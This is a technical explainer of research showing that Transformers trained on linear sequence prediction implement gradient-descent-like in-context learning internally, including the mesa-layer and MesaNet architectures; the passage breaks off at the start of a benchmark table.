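# Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers: in-context learning as internal gradient descent

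## In-context learning and how one attention layer can take a gradient step

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and, most commonly, predicts how it continues. Most large language models are Transformers. The sequence is made up of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and vectors of numbers in the experiments described here. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts well on a large body of sequences, and the parameters are then fixed. Yet a trained Transformer often predicts better late in a sequence than early in it. A language model that reads a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, for example, can often do the next one. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this improvement in predictions as a model reads more of its input, with no change to its parameters.

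*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for in-context learning in small Transformers trained on artificial sequences. It proposes that during a forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers), the network fits a linear model to the part of the sequence it has read so far, using steps that resemble gradient descent. The network then predicts with the fitted model.

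The vocabulary of mesa-optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses *mesa* ("below") as the counterpart of *meta* ("above"). The base optimizer is the training procedure that sets the network's parameters, here gradient descent on next-token prediction error. A mesa-optimizer is an optimization process that the network learns during training and then runs itself, and its mesa-objective is the quantity it minimizes. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer more strictly, requiring an internal search.

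### Least squares, gradient descent and attention

Suppose there are $n$ pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$, and some matrix $\Phi$ roughly turns each input $x_i$ into its target $y_i$. The method of least squares picks the matrix with the smallest sum of squared errors,

$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y_i - \Phi x_i\|^2 .$$

An exact formula for the best $\Phi$ exists, but it involves inverting a matrix. Gradient descent avoids the inversion. It starts from some guess $\Phi_0$, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the opposite way by an amount that a step size $\eta$ controls. For least squares one step gives

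$$\Phi_1 = \Phi_0 + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \Phi_0 x_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

Each pair contributes its current error, multiplied by its input. If the starting guess is zero, the result is just $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$.

Attention is the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions. At each position $t$ an attention layer multiplies the token $e_t$ by three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then takes the dot product of the current query with the key at every position up to the current one. These scores decide how much of each position's value goes into a weighted sum, and the layer multiplies that sum by a further matrix $P$ and adds it to the current token. One such set of matrices is a head, and a layer can have several. In the standard design a function called softmax first converts the scores into positive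 weights that add up to one. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + P \sum_{t'=1}^{t} v_{t'}\,(k_{t'}^\top q_t) \;=\; e_t + P\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} v_{t'} k_{t'}^\top\Big) q_t .$$

The bracket in the second form is a matrix that the layer builds from the context and applies to the query. It has the same structure as the gradient step from zero, with values in place of targets and keys in place of inputs, which is why this computation can be connected with learning. In the early 1990s, long before the Transformer, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a network could generate a temporary weight matrix for itself, an idea known as fast weights.

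Most deployed language models keep the softmax. Theorists drop it because this makes the algebra tractable and because earlier experiments without it reproduced many phenomena of ordinary Transformers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) cites those experiments as its reason for using linear attention.

### From regression tasks to next-token prediction

The first version of the result, from December 2022, concerned regression. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave a linear attention layer ten input-target pairs from a random linear function, then one more input whose target it had to predict. Each pair was already combined in a single token. The function was new for each task, so the layer had to infer it from the ten pairs.

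The researchers first wrote weights by hand that make a single attention layer perform exactly one gradient step, then trained another layer from a random start. The two layers had identical losses, and the linear models they produced from the same context were almost perfectly aligned. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained and hand-written weights left the loss unchanged, which is hard to explain unless both sets of weights encode the same procedure. A gradient step tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 overshoots on larger inputs, and the trained layer's error also grew in the same way. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well.

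This is strong evidence about that setting, though the setting made the outcome fairly likely. The network was trained to solve regression problems, with each input already paired with its target and the error computed only on the final answer. Language models are instead trained autoregressively. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and nothing marks one token as an input and another as its target. The earlier paper stated its hypothesis for autoregressive training but did not test it there. Testing it there is the later paper's main novelty.

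The test required sequences that a linear model can predict but that no network can memorize. Von Oswald and colleagues generated them from a hidden state $h_t$ that starts at random and evolves by

$$h_{t+1} = W h_t + \text{noise},$$

where $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Such matrices keep long sequences from exploding or dying away. The researchers drew a fresh $W$ for every sequence, so a network that stored one particular $W$ in its parameters could not reach the minimal loss. It has to estimate $W$ from the sequence in front of it. They meant this as a highly simplified stand-in for the diversity of real text.

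The task has three variants:

- In the fully observed variant the network sees the whole state, ten numbers at each of 50 positions in the standard set-up.
- In the partially observed variant it sees only five numbers, which a second random matrix, also new for each sequence, computes from a state of fifteen. A single observation then no longer determines the next, and a good predictor has to combine several.
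- In the nonlinear variant the state passes through a small neural network before $W$ multiplies it, so a linear model works only after a suitable transformation of the data.

Take the fully observed case and write $s_t$ for the element at position $t$. By then the network has seen the pairs $(s_1,s_2), (s_2,s_3), \dots, (s_{t-1},s_t)$, each of which shows what $W$ does to one vector. The hypothesis is that the forward pass treats these pairs as a training set, reduces the mesa-objective

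$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

by gradient-like steps, and outputs $\Phi s_t$ as its prediction of $s_{t+1}$. In the other two variants the same procedure would run on several past observations joined together, or on transformed ones.

### One head, one step

Whether a Transformer could do this at all is a question of algebra, which Proposition 1 of the paper settles for a single step. It assumes that each token has three channels,

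$$e_t = [\,\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}\,],$$

holding the starting model's prediction, the current element and the previous element. (For the first token, take $s_0 = 0$.) The behaviour of a linear attention head depends only on two matrix products, $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$. Each divides into a three-by-three grid of blocks, with one row and one column per channel. The construction sets every block to zero except three, given here by row and then column:

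$$(W_K^\top W_Q)_{3,2} = I, \qquad (P W_V)_{1,2} = \eta I, \qquad (P W_V)_{1,3} = -\eta\Phi_0 .$$

The first product determines the attention scores. Its one nonzero block pairs the current element $s_t$ from the query token with the previous element $s_{t'-1}$ stored in each token $t'$, so the score is $s_{t'-1}^\top s_t$, the dot product of an old input with the new one.

The second product controls what each token contributes. The block $\eta I$ picks out the target $s_{t'}$, and the block $-\eta\Phi_0$ subtracts what the starting model would have predicted for it from $s_{t'-1}$. What remains is the starting model's error on that pair, times the step size. Both blocks sit in the top row, so the result lands in the first channel, and the zeros elsewhere leave the other two channels alone. Multiplying contributions by scores and adding them up gives

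$$\eta\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\big(s_{t'}-\Phi_0 s_{t'-1}\big)\,s_{t'-1}^\top s_t \;=\; -\eta\,\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\,s_t .$$

The layer adds this to the first channel's existing content, giving $\big(\Phi_0-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\big)s_t$. This is exactly the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step on all the pairs so far. Every position gets its own step on its own training set in the same pass. The layer never computes the updated matrix explicitly, only its product with $s_t$. The trained parameters encode the starting point $\Phi_0$ and the step size $\eta$, and the context supplies the data.

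One questionable assumption is the token format, since ordinary tokens do not carry a copy of their predecessor. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) proved that a softmax attention layer with two heads can produce tokens in this format to any desired precision, but they still call it a strong assumption that earlier layers will do so. Whether training produces this copying step, known as token binding, is an empirical question.

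The construction also omits the softmax, which may matter little for very long contexts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, as the context grows, the output of one softmax head on regression data comes to point in the same direction as a gradient step from zero, although its length can differ. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates the training of a softmax layer on long prompts to that of a linear layer on infinitely long ones. Neither result covers a context of 50 elements. When Sander and colleagues added softmax to a one-layer model of a closely related task, it failed to learn the rule that the linear version had found. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the one-step construction for regression but warns that practical Transformers violate its assumptions and that it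 does not explain their observed behaviour. That is right about the algebra alone, since Proposition 1 establishes that a layer *can* take a gradient step, and finding out whether one does requires examining trained networks.

### The trouble with a fixed step size

A small example shows how well the construction can work and where it fails. Let $W$ be a quarter turn in the plane, with no noise, so that the sequence $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ repeats. One gradient step of size 1 from $\Phi_0 = 0$ gives a fitted matrix equal to the sum of each target times its transposed input. In the table, semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

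| Pairs read | Fitted matrix | Current element | Prediction | True next element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0 0; 1 0] | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | [0 −1; 1 0] | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | [0 −1; 2 0] | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | [0 −2; 2 0] | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

After two pairs, the single step recovers $W$ exactly. After three, the matrix is wrong, but the prediction is still correct because the current element has no component along the direction that the sum has counted twice. After four, the fitted matrix is $2W$, so the extra data has made the prediction twice as long as it should be.

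This happens because the mesa-objective is a sum over pairs, so its gradient grows with the context. Without noise, every target equals $W$ times its input, and a gradient step from zero gives $\eta W M$, where $M=\sum_{t'} s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top$ sums the outer products of the inputs with themselves. Here $M$ is the identity matrix after two pairs and twice the identity after four. Halving the step size would correct the fourth prediction but make the second too small. The step size that minimizes the total squared error over those two positions is 0.6, which makes the predictions 0.6 and 1.2 times their correct values.

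This difficulty did not show up in most of the 2022 regression experiments, because they used the same number of pairs in every task and one step size could suit them all. For a regression setting of that kind, with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) gives the best weight for each example as $1/(n+d+1)$. In ten dimensions that is 1/21 for ten examples and 1/111 for a hundred. A next-token predictor faces every context length within a single sequence, so its layer needs a compromise step size. Sander and colleagues calculated it for noiseless sequences whose matrices are complex counterparts of rotations and commute with one another. For sequences of up to $T_{\max}$ elements, the best single step size approaches $3/(2T_{\max})$. In their set-up the best step for a context of length $T$ is about $1/T$,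 so the compromise suits contexts of roughly two thirds of the maximum length and is too small for shorter ones and too large for longer ones.

A single linear layer cannot avoid this compromise. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear regression data, one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. The ideal answer requires the inverse of a matrix like $M$, while the layer can compute only much simpler functions of the inputs. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training finds this optimum for a one-layer model on sequences of the form $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, provided the data meet a certain condition. Doing better requires more layers, which can approximate the inverse and so rescale the problem before the final step. This rescaling is called preconditioning.

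## What the trained Transformers do, from the first layer to the last

In their most realistic experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer softmax Transformers on the bare sequence, adding only positional encodings (extra numbers that mark each element's place). Proposition 1 assumes tokens that already pair inputs with targets, but these networks have to assemble the pairs before they can fit a linear model to the context.

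### Pairing each element with its predecessor

The first layer performs token binding, which combines each element with the one before it. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the attention of its heads falls on the current and previous positions, whatever the elements there contain. The researchers also measured how much the layer's output changes when each earlier element changes slightly, and the current and previous elements had the most effect. Finally, they used linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a given quantity from a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs. At position 50, the probes recovered both the current and the preceding element with very low error.

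One step back is enough here because the next state depends only on the current one. It is not enough in the partially observed task, with its $n_s = 5$ visible numbers and $n_h = 15$ hidden ones. Let $C$ be the matrix that turns a state into an observation. Without noise, $k$ successive observations joined into one long vector satisfy

$$z_t = \begin{bmatrix} s_{t-k+1}\\ \vdots\\ s_t\end{bmatrix} = O_k\,h_{t-k+1}, \qquad O_k=\begin{bmatrix} C\\ CW\\ \vdots\\ CW^{k-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

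A window of $k$ observations gives $k n_s$ linear equations in the $n_h$ unknown components of the hidden state. If $k n_s \ge n_h$ and enough of the equations are independent, the window determines the hidden state, and therefore the next window. The fixed matrix $O_k W O_k^{\dagger}$ maps one window to the next: $O_k^{\dagger}$ recovers the state from the window, $W$ advances the state, and $O_k$ produces the new window. A linear model therefore works again, with windows in place of single elements. With $n_s = 5$ and $n_h = 15$, the window needs at least three observations. A longer window helps when there is noise, and the best prediction is still a linear function of the window.

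In this task, the first-layer output of the trained networks did depend on observations from further back, including several earlier ones. How many the networks kept depended on the width of their internal tokens. The researchers varied this width from 5 to 80 numbers, and probes recovered earlier observations more clearly from the wider networks.

### Rescaling the problem before the final step

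Once the pairs are in place, repeating the one-step construction in each remaining layer does not produce ordinary gradient descent. A second step at position $t$ requires the errors that the model fitted at $t$ makes on all the earlier pairs. But an earlier position has no access to later ones, so it holds the prediction of a model fitted to less data. The layer would add up the errors of many different models, which should work worse than true gradient descent.

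Proposition 2 uses the layers differently. It starts from a regularized version of the mesa-objective, which adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}$ times the sum of the squared entries of $\Phi$. The exact solution then predicts

$$\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top\Big)A^{-1}s_t, \qquad A = S S^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the inputs $s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}$. The first bracket is what a single gradient step from zero computes when its step size is 1. If earlier layers replace the current element $s_t$ with $x = A^{-1}s_t$, one final gradient step therefore lands on the exact solution. This is the preconditioning.

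Finding $x$ means solving the equation $Ax = s_t$, and a network can do that by repeated correction. It starts from $x=0$ and at each layer adds a fraction $a$ of the remaining discrepancy:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a\,(s_t - A x).$$

The only difficult part is computing $SS^\top x = \sum_{t'} s_{t'}(s_{t'}^\top x)$. A linear attention layer does this with $x$ as the query and the earlier inputs as both keys and values. The rest is scaling and addition, so no layer has to store the inverse matrix. Each position needs only the original inputs before it, which every layer can pass along unchanged, so the restriction that undermines stacked gradient steps is not a problem here.

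The paper derives this update from the Neumann series, the matrix counterpart of $1/(1-r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots$. Its main derivation appears to contain an error, using the current estimate $x$ where it should use $s_t$. That version would repeatedly multiply $x$ by the same matrix and not converge to the solution. An appendix gives the same recursion for the mesa-layer with the missing term included.

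The quarter-turn example shows the effect. After four pairs $SS^\top$ is twice the identity, so with $\lambda = 1$ the matrix $A$ is $3I$. Take $a = 1/4$:

| Corrections | $x$ as a multiple of $s_t$ | Prediction as a multiple of the true next element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.656 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The fitted matrix approaches $\tfrac{2}{3}W$, whereas a single gradient step of size 1 gave $2W$. The penalty causes the shortfall, which shrinks with more data because the limit after any even number $n$ of pairs is $n/(n+2)$ times $W$. The overshoot of the unrescaled step keeps growing as pairs are added.

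The step size $a$ still matters. Each correction multiplies the remaining error by $I - aA$, so the process converges only if $a$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$. In the example, $a=1/4$ stops converging at 14 pairs. A network can manage this to some extent by using a different $a$ in each layer. It can also speed up convergence by adding a term based on the previous correction, which is called Chebyshev iteration.

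### Evidence from models without softmax

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained linear-attention Transformers on tokens they had already paired by hand, because the weights of such models are the easiest to interpret.

In a single layer with two heads, the dominant pattern in the trained weights was that of Proposition 1. Across five training runs in the 2023 version of the paper, the trained layer's loss was 0.892 to 0.894, compared with 0.902 to 0.915 for one gradient step with a tuned step size. When the researchers edited the layer's algorithm to keep only the terms that make up a gradient step from a simple starting model, the loss was 0.901 to 0.941. When they removed the two gradient terms and kept the others, it rose to between 1.72 and 1.76. This is better evidence than a matching loss because it shows that the layer's performance depends on those terms. The trained layer's small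 remaining advantage may come from averaging past elements, which the paper suggests as a way to make up for having only one step.

A six-layer model is harder to decode. Each head's behaviour depends on two 40-by-40 matrix products, or 3,200 numbers. These products consist mostly of blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the researchers replaced each block with its average multiple and described a head with 16 numbers. Averaging the compressed and the trained weights left the loss almost unchanged. The compression shows that the network has learned something simple and regular, but not that it has learned Proposition 2. Describing all 24 heads still takes 384 numbers, and the researchers concede in the 2023 version that the resulting formula is hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm.

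The researchers therefore used probes to try to recover the next element $s_{t+1}$ and the preconditioned input $A^{-1}s_t$. The next element should become easier to recover from layer to layer if successive layers improve a prediction, and the preconditioned input should too if the layers carry out the corrections of Proposition 2. Both probes improved with depth and with context length. In the 2023 version, they concluded that the network had learned a hybrid algorithm that improves its prediction and rescales the problem at the same time.

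The second target, $A^{-1}s_t$, is more telling because the training objective never includes it, whereas any network that predicts well will contain a good estimate of $s_{t+1}$ somewhere. The researchers also fed the recovered vectors into a single gradient step in place of the raw elements, and its predictions improved significantly. Still, a probe only shows that a linear regression can extract a quantity from the network. The network might not use that quantity, or might use something merely correlated with it. Settling this would require altering the quantity inside the network and checking that the predictions change as the theory requires.

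### Evidence from standard Transformers

The full softmax models also have to learn their own internal representation of the elements, and their weights are too hard to read directly. But the probes show the two stages more distinctly than in the linear models. The preconditioned input becomes gradually easier to recover from layer to layer, while the probe for the next element improves abruptly at the last layer. This is consistent with a network that first preconditions its inputs and then takes a gradient step in the last layer.

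The propositions leave out softmax, which could be a problem for this interpretation. To test how much softmax matters, the researchers trained a linear attention layer to imitate each softmax layer on the same inputs, then swapped it into the network. They did this for elements with 4 to 60 dimensions, using contexts four times as long as the number of dimensions. When the dimension was high enough, linear layers could replace the softmax layers after the first with little loss of accuracy. In one two-layer model with 20-dimensional elements, the imitation's weights also looked surprisingly similar to the original's.

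Induction heads offer a rival explanation of in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, it predicts B when A appears again, which *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* calls a match-and-copy operation. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested such heads as the mechanism of in-context learning, on evidence they described as preliminary and indirect. An induction head also needs an earlier layer to attach each token to its predecessor, so token binding fits both explanations equally well, and they differ in what happens after it.

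For sequences of vectors, exact repeats are rare, and the natural counterpart of an induction head looks for near matches. It predicts a weighted average of past successors,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{t'<t} e^{\beta s_{t'}^\top s_t}\, s_{t'+1}}{\sum_{t'<t} e^{\beta s_{t'}^\top s_t}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the past elements most similar to the current one. This works only if something similar has occurred before, which becomes less likely as the dimension grows. Among 16 random directions in 4 dimensions, the closest to a new one is typically about 35 degrees away. Among 240 random directions in 60 dimensions, it is about 70 degrees away, so even the best match says little about what follows. Least squares does not need a close match, because it combines what it has learned about different directions. Without noise, 60 independent pairs determine a 60-dimensional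 $W$ completely.

von Oswald and colleagues compared the two methods at several noise levels and found that near-match retrieval deteriorated with dimension in this way. Together with the successful linear replacements, this makes retrieval an unlikely explanation for the high-dimensional models. At low dimension the question is more open, because retrieval is workable there and the linear replacements are less faithful.

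The researchers also compared how prediction error changed as the context grew. The errors of three- and seven-layer Transformers closely followed those of three and seven steps of the hand-built algorithm in Proposition 2. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for its own best performance, not to match the networks, so the agreement is harder to dismiss as curve fitting. The seven-layer result also held in the partially observed and nonlinear tasks, though the algorithm was given the last five observations already joined together in the first and the data generator's own nonlinear transformation in the second.

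Matching error curves do not show that two methods use the same algorithm, because any two good methods for the same problem will approach the lowest achievable error. The three-layer comparison is more informative, since methods have more room to differ after only three steps. Layers also don't correspond exactly to steps. If the first of seven layers is used for copying, only six remain to carry out seven steps.

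### What happens when the sequences change

A control experiment makes it unlikely that the probes would find preconditioning in every Transformer that predicts linear sequences, which would make them weak evidence of how this one works. von Oswald and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on sequences that all shared one orthogonal matrix $W$ and differed only in their starting state. The networks could now store $W$ in their parameters, and evidently did, since their error was already very low early in the sequence. A one-layer model far outperformed a gradient step, and its weights lost most of their clear structure. In six-layer models, the probe for the preconditioned input performed poorly and barely improved with depth. The signs of mesa-optimization thus appeared only when the task required fitting $W$ in context.

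The evidence is less consistent for contracting dynamics, in which $W$ shrinks vectors over time. The 2023 version reported that converging sequences led to different algorithms, and noted that copying the last element can be an excellent prediction once a sequence has settled down. The 2024 version reported the opposite for matrices with eigenvalues between 0.3 and 0.9. A single layer again matched one gradient step and had cleanly structured weights, and the probes of a six-layer model again improved with depth. The later version calls this result preliminary. About 2% of the sequences in the experiment reached very large values, which the researchers clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The two reports are compatible if the outcome depends on how quickly the sequences contract, but they do not justify a general claim about contracting systems.

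### Regression without retraining

A network that has learned to fit linear models to sequences should also be able to solve regression problems, even though training never included any. The researchers tested this by giving trained Transformers, with their parameters fixed, sequences of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, where each $x_i$ is random and $y_i = Wx_i$. The error first rose as the networks read more examples, a pattern called early ascent, and then fell.

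Token binding explains the rise in error. The first layer pairs every element with its predecessor, so $n$ examples produce $n$ correct pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and $n-1$ spurious pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, whose members are unrelated. With few pairs, a linear model can fit the spurious ones closely, which distorts its predictions. With more pairs, the distortions increasingly cancel out. Ordinary least squares on the same mixture of pairs showed a similar rise and fall. This supports the theory, which accounts for a specific mistake as well as for good performance.

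The spurious pairs also limit how well such a learner can do. Half of its inputs are $x$ vectors, whose targets are $Wx$, and nearly all the rest are $y$ vectors, whose targets average to zero. Both are spread evenly over all directions, so least squares converges to $\tfrac{1}{2}W$ as the number of examples grows. Its squared error approaches a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

To keep each $y_i$ from directly preceding an unrelated $x_{i+1}$, the researchers inserted the same extra token after every pair and tuned only that token's numbers, using 5,000 steps of gradient descent on regression problems. This improved the predictions considerably. A tuned prefix of 20 tokens improved them further, mainly for the first few examples. The networks also showed some ability to learn a second regression task, with a different $W$, directly after the first. A plain least-squares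 fit to the whole context would switch between the two only gradually, because it would still include the pairs from the first task.

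## The mesa-layer: an attention layer that solves the problem exactly

The corrections in Proposition 2 approach the least-squares solution gradually, and each one requires an attention layer. If trained Transformers work this way, a single layer that outputs the exact solution should do at least as well as a stack of ordinary ones. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer, to test their hypothesis and to achieve more with fewer layers.

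### How the layer finds the solution

In a mesa-layer, keys, values and queries have fixed roles in a regression problem. The keys are the training inputs, the values are their targets and the query is the test input. At each position $t$, every head finds the matrix

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|_F^2$$

and applies it to the query. The last term is the same penalty on squared entries as in Proposition 2. As in ordinary attention, the layer multiplies the result by $P$ and adds it to the token. Training sets $\lambda$ along with the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries.

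Suppose an earlier layer has already bound each element to its predecessor. The token at position $t'$ can then supply $s_{t'-1}$ as its key and $s_{t'}$ as its value, while the current token supplies $s_t$ as the query. With these choices, the layer minimizes the regularized mesa-objective and outputs a prediction of $s_{t+1}$.

The solution has a closed form:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} v_{t'}k_{t'}^\top\Big)R_t, \qquad R_t = \Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} k_{t'}k_{t'}^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

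The first factor is the matrix that linear attention builds, so only $R_t$ is new. When $\lambda$ is very small, $R_t$ is close to $\lambda I$, so the layer behaves like linear attention with its output scaled by $\lambda$.

Inverting a matrix from scratch at every position would be expensive. But each token adds only one outer product, $k_tk_t^\top$, and for a change of that kind the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

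$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t}, \qquad R_0=\lambda I.$$

This procedure, called recursive least squares, needs only multiplications and division by a single number. For the quarter-turn sequence with $\lambda = 1$ it gives:

| Pairs read | $R_t$ | Fitted matrix | Prediction | True next element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diag(1/2, 1) | [0 0; 1/2 0] | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
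| 2 | diag(1/2, 1/2) | [0 −1/2; 1/2 0] | (0, −1/2) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | diag(1/3, 1/2) | [0 −1/2; 2/3 0] | (1/2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | diag(1/3, 1/3) | [0 −2/3; 2/3 0] | (0, 2/3) | (0, 1) |

Each time an input repeats a direction, the matching entry of $R_t$ shrinks. This offsets the double counting that made the single gradient step produce $2W$. After four pairs, the result is $\tfrac23 W$, the limit that the repeated corrections approached. With a weaker penalty ($\lambda = 100$), the fitted matrix would be about $0.995\,W$, but a stronger penalty is better for noisy data, so it makes sense to learn $\lambda$ during training.

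### Fast weights, DeltaNet and the intention layer

The inputs in this example are either parallel or at right angles. Keys that overlap partially show better how the mesa-layer differs from its relatives. Suppose the first key is (1, 0) with target 1, and the second is (0.6, 0.8) with target 0. After reading both pairs once, three update rules give the following results:

| Rule | Fitted weights | Prediction for first key (target 1) | Prediction for second key (target 0) |
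|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| DeltaNet, step size 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Mesa-layer, negligible penalty | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

Linear attention, like Schmidhuber's original fast weights, adds each pair regardless of what the matrix already predicts, so the first pair distorts the answer for the second.

DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber introduced in 2021, takes one gradient step per token, on that token's error alone:

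$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t-\Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

In the example, this corrects the second prediction but spoils the first. DeltaNet would have to process the pairs several times to get both right, whereas the mesa-layer fits all the pairs so far at once.

The two rules differ only in how they apply the error. In DeltaNet's update, $k_t$ determines both the error and the direction of the correction. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) prove in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* that replacing the final $k_t$ with $R_{t-1}k_t/(1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t)$ and setting $\beta_t=1$ produces the exact regularized solution at every step. In the example, the new direction is (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to the first key, so the correction does not change the first prediction.

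The intention layer, which Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki proposed in 2023, already used the same closed-form formula, but fit it to the whole sequence at once. The mesa-layer restricts each fit to the tokens read so far, as next-token prediction requires.

### First results on artificial sequences and on text

A single mesa-layer predicted better than six layers of linear attention when the researchers paired the tokens by hand. They then compared a two-layer hybrid, one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer, with the seven-layer softmax Transformers on sequences without this pairing. The hybrid performed best on all three variants of the task.

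Networks with two mesa-layers generally did worse than the hybrid, and their first layer bound neighbouring elements less clearly. Softmax can put almost all its weight on one position, which makes it good at copying. The hybrid's success therefore fits the proposed division of labour between copying and regression.

The hypothesis could have failed this test, but passing it is modest evidence. Least squares is close to the best possible method for these sequences, so a layer that computes it should do well regardless of how standard Transformers work. The design also doesn't guarantee that a trained mesa-layer will learn in context. In the control experiment where all sequences shared one matrix $W$, a single mesa-layer also outperformed any in-context fit, which suggests that it had stored $W$ in its parameters.

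Von Oswald and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Every model began with a softmax layer, followed by layers that were all softmax, all linear or all mesa-layers. The models had almost the same number of parameters and read up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The researchers measured the prediction loss and an in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between an early and a late position.

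Mesa hybrids beat linear hybrids on both measures in every configuration. They essentially matched pure softmax in two-layer models without feedforward blocks, but fell short of it in four-layer models with those blocks. Both kinds of hybrid applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to keys and queries, which substantially improved their performance. The researchers acknowledge that a designed layer performing well on text does not show that ordinary language models carry out the same computation.

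### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was too slow to scale much further. The whole sequence is available in advance during training, so softmax and linear attention can process all positions at once, but the mesa-layer has to process them one at a time because each $R_t$ depends on $R_{t-1}$. Von Oswald and colleagues saved memory by running the recursion backwards when computing gradients, but this didn't remove the sequential computation.

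It also lacked working forget gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, that reduce the weight of older data. In the recursion, forgetting weakens the penalty along with the data, which makes the calculation numerically unstable.

The successor, which von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) present in *MesaNet*, replaces the recursion for $R_t$ with two running sums:

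$$G_t = \gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top, \qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top .$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the forget gate, and $\beta_t$ is an input gate that controls how much the new token counts. The layer solves $(H_t+\Lambda)x_t=q_t$ for $x_t$ and outputs $G_tx_t$. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ is a penalty that stays constant over time.

To solve the equation, the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate step by step and chooses each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Multiplying $H_t$ by a vector $p$ takes the most computation in each step. Apart from the gates, that product is $\sum_{t'} k_{t'}(k_{t'}^\top p)$, which is linear attention with the keys also serving as values. Proposition 2 uses the same operation but spreads the steps over several layers.

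Fast methods for linear attention therefore also work for the mesa-layer. The training program splits the sequence into chunks, carries the running sums from one chunk to the next, and processes all positions within a chunk in parallel. With zero solver steps, $x_t$ equals $q_t$ and the layer becomes gated linear attention. With $k$ steps, it needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic.

At 400 million parameters, the original layer was about ten times slower. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was about 23% worse, which the researchers attributed to its lack of forget gates. They dropped this layer and trained MesaNets of up to 1 billion parameters on as many as 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained Transformers and several recurrent models, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of the keys and values of every past token. All the models had the same surrounding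 architecture, data and parameter count, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each.

The benchmark scores of five of the largest models appear below. "Global" reasoning covers benchmarks on which Transformers improve markedly when they can attend to more text, and "local" reasoning covers those on which they hardly improve.

| Model (1 billion parameters) | In-context recall | Global reasoning | Local reasoning |
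|---|---|---|---|
| MesaNet | 41.8 | 45.0 | 50.5 |
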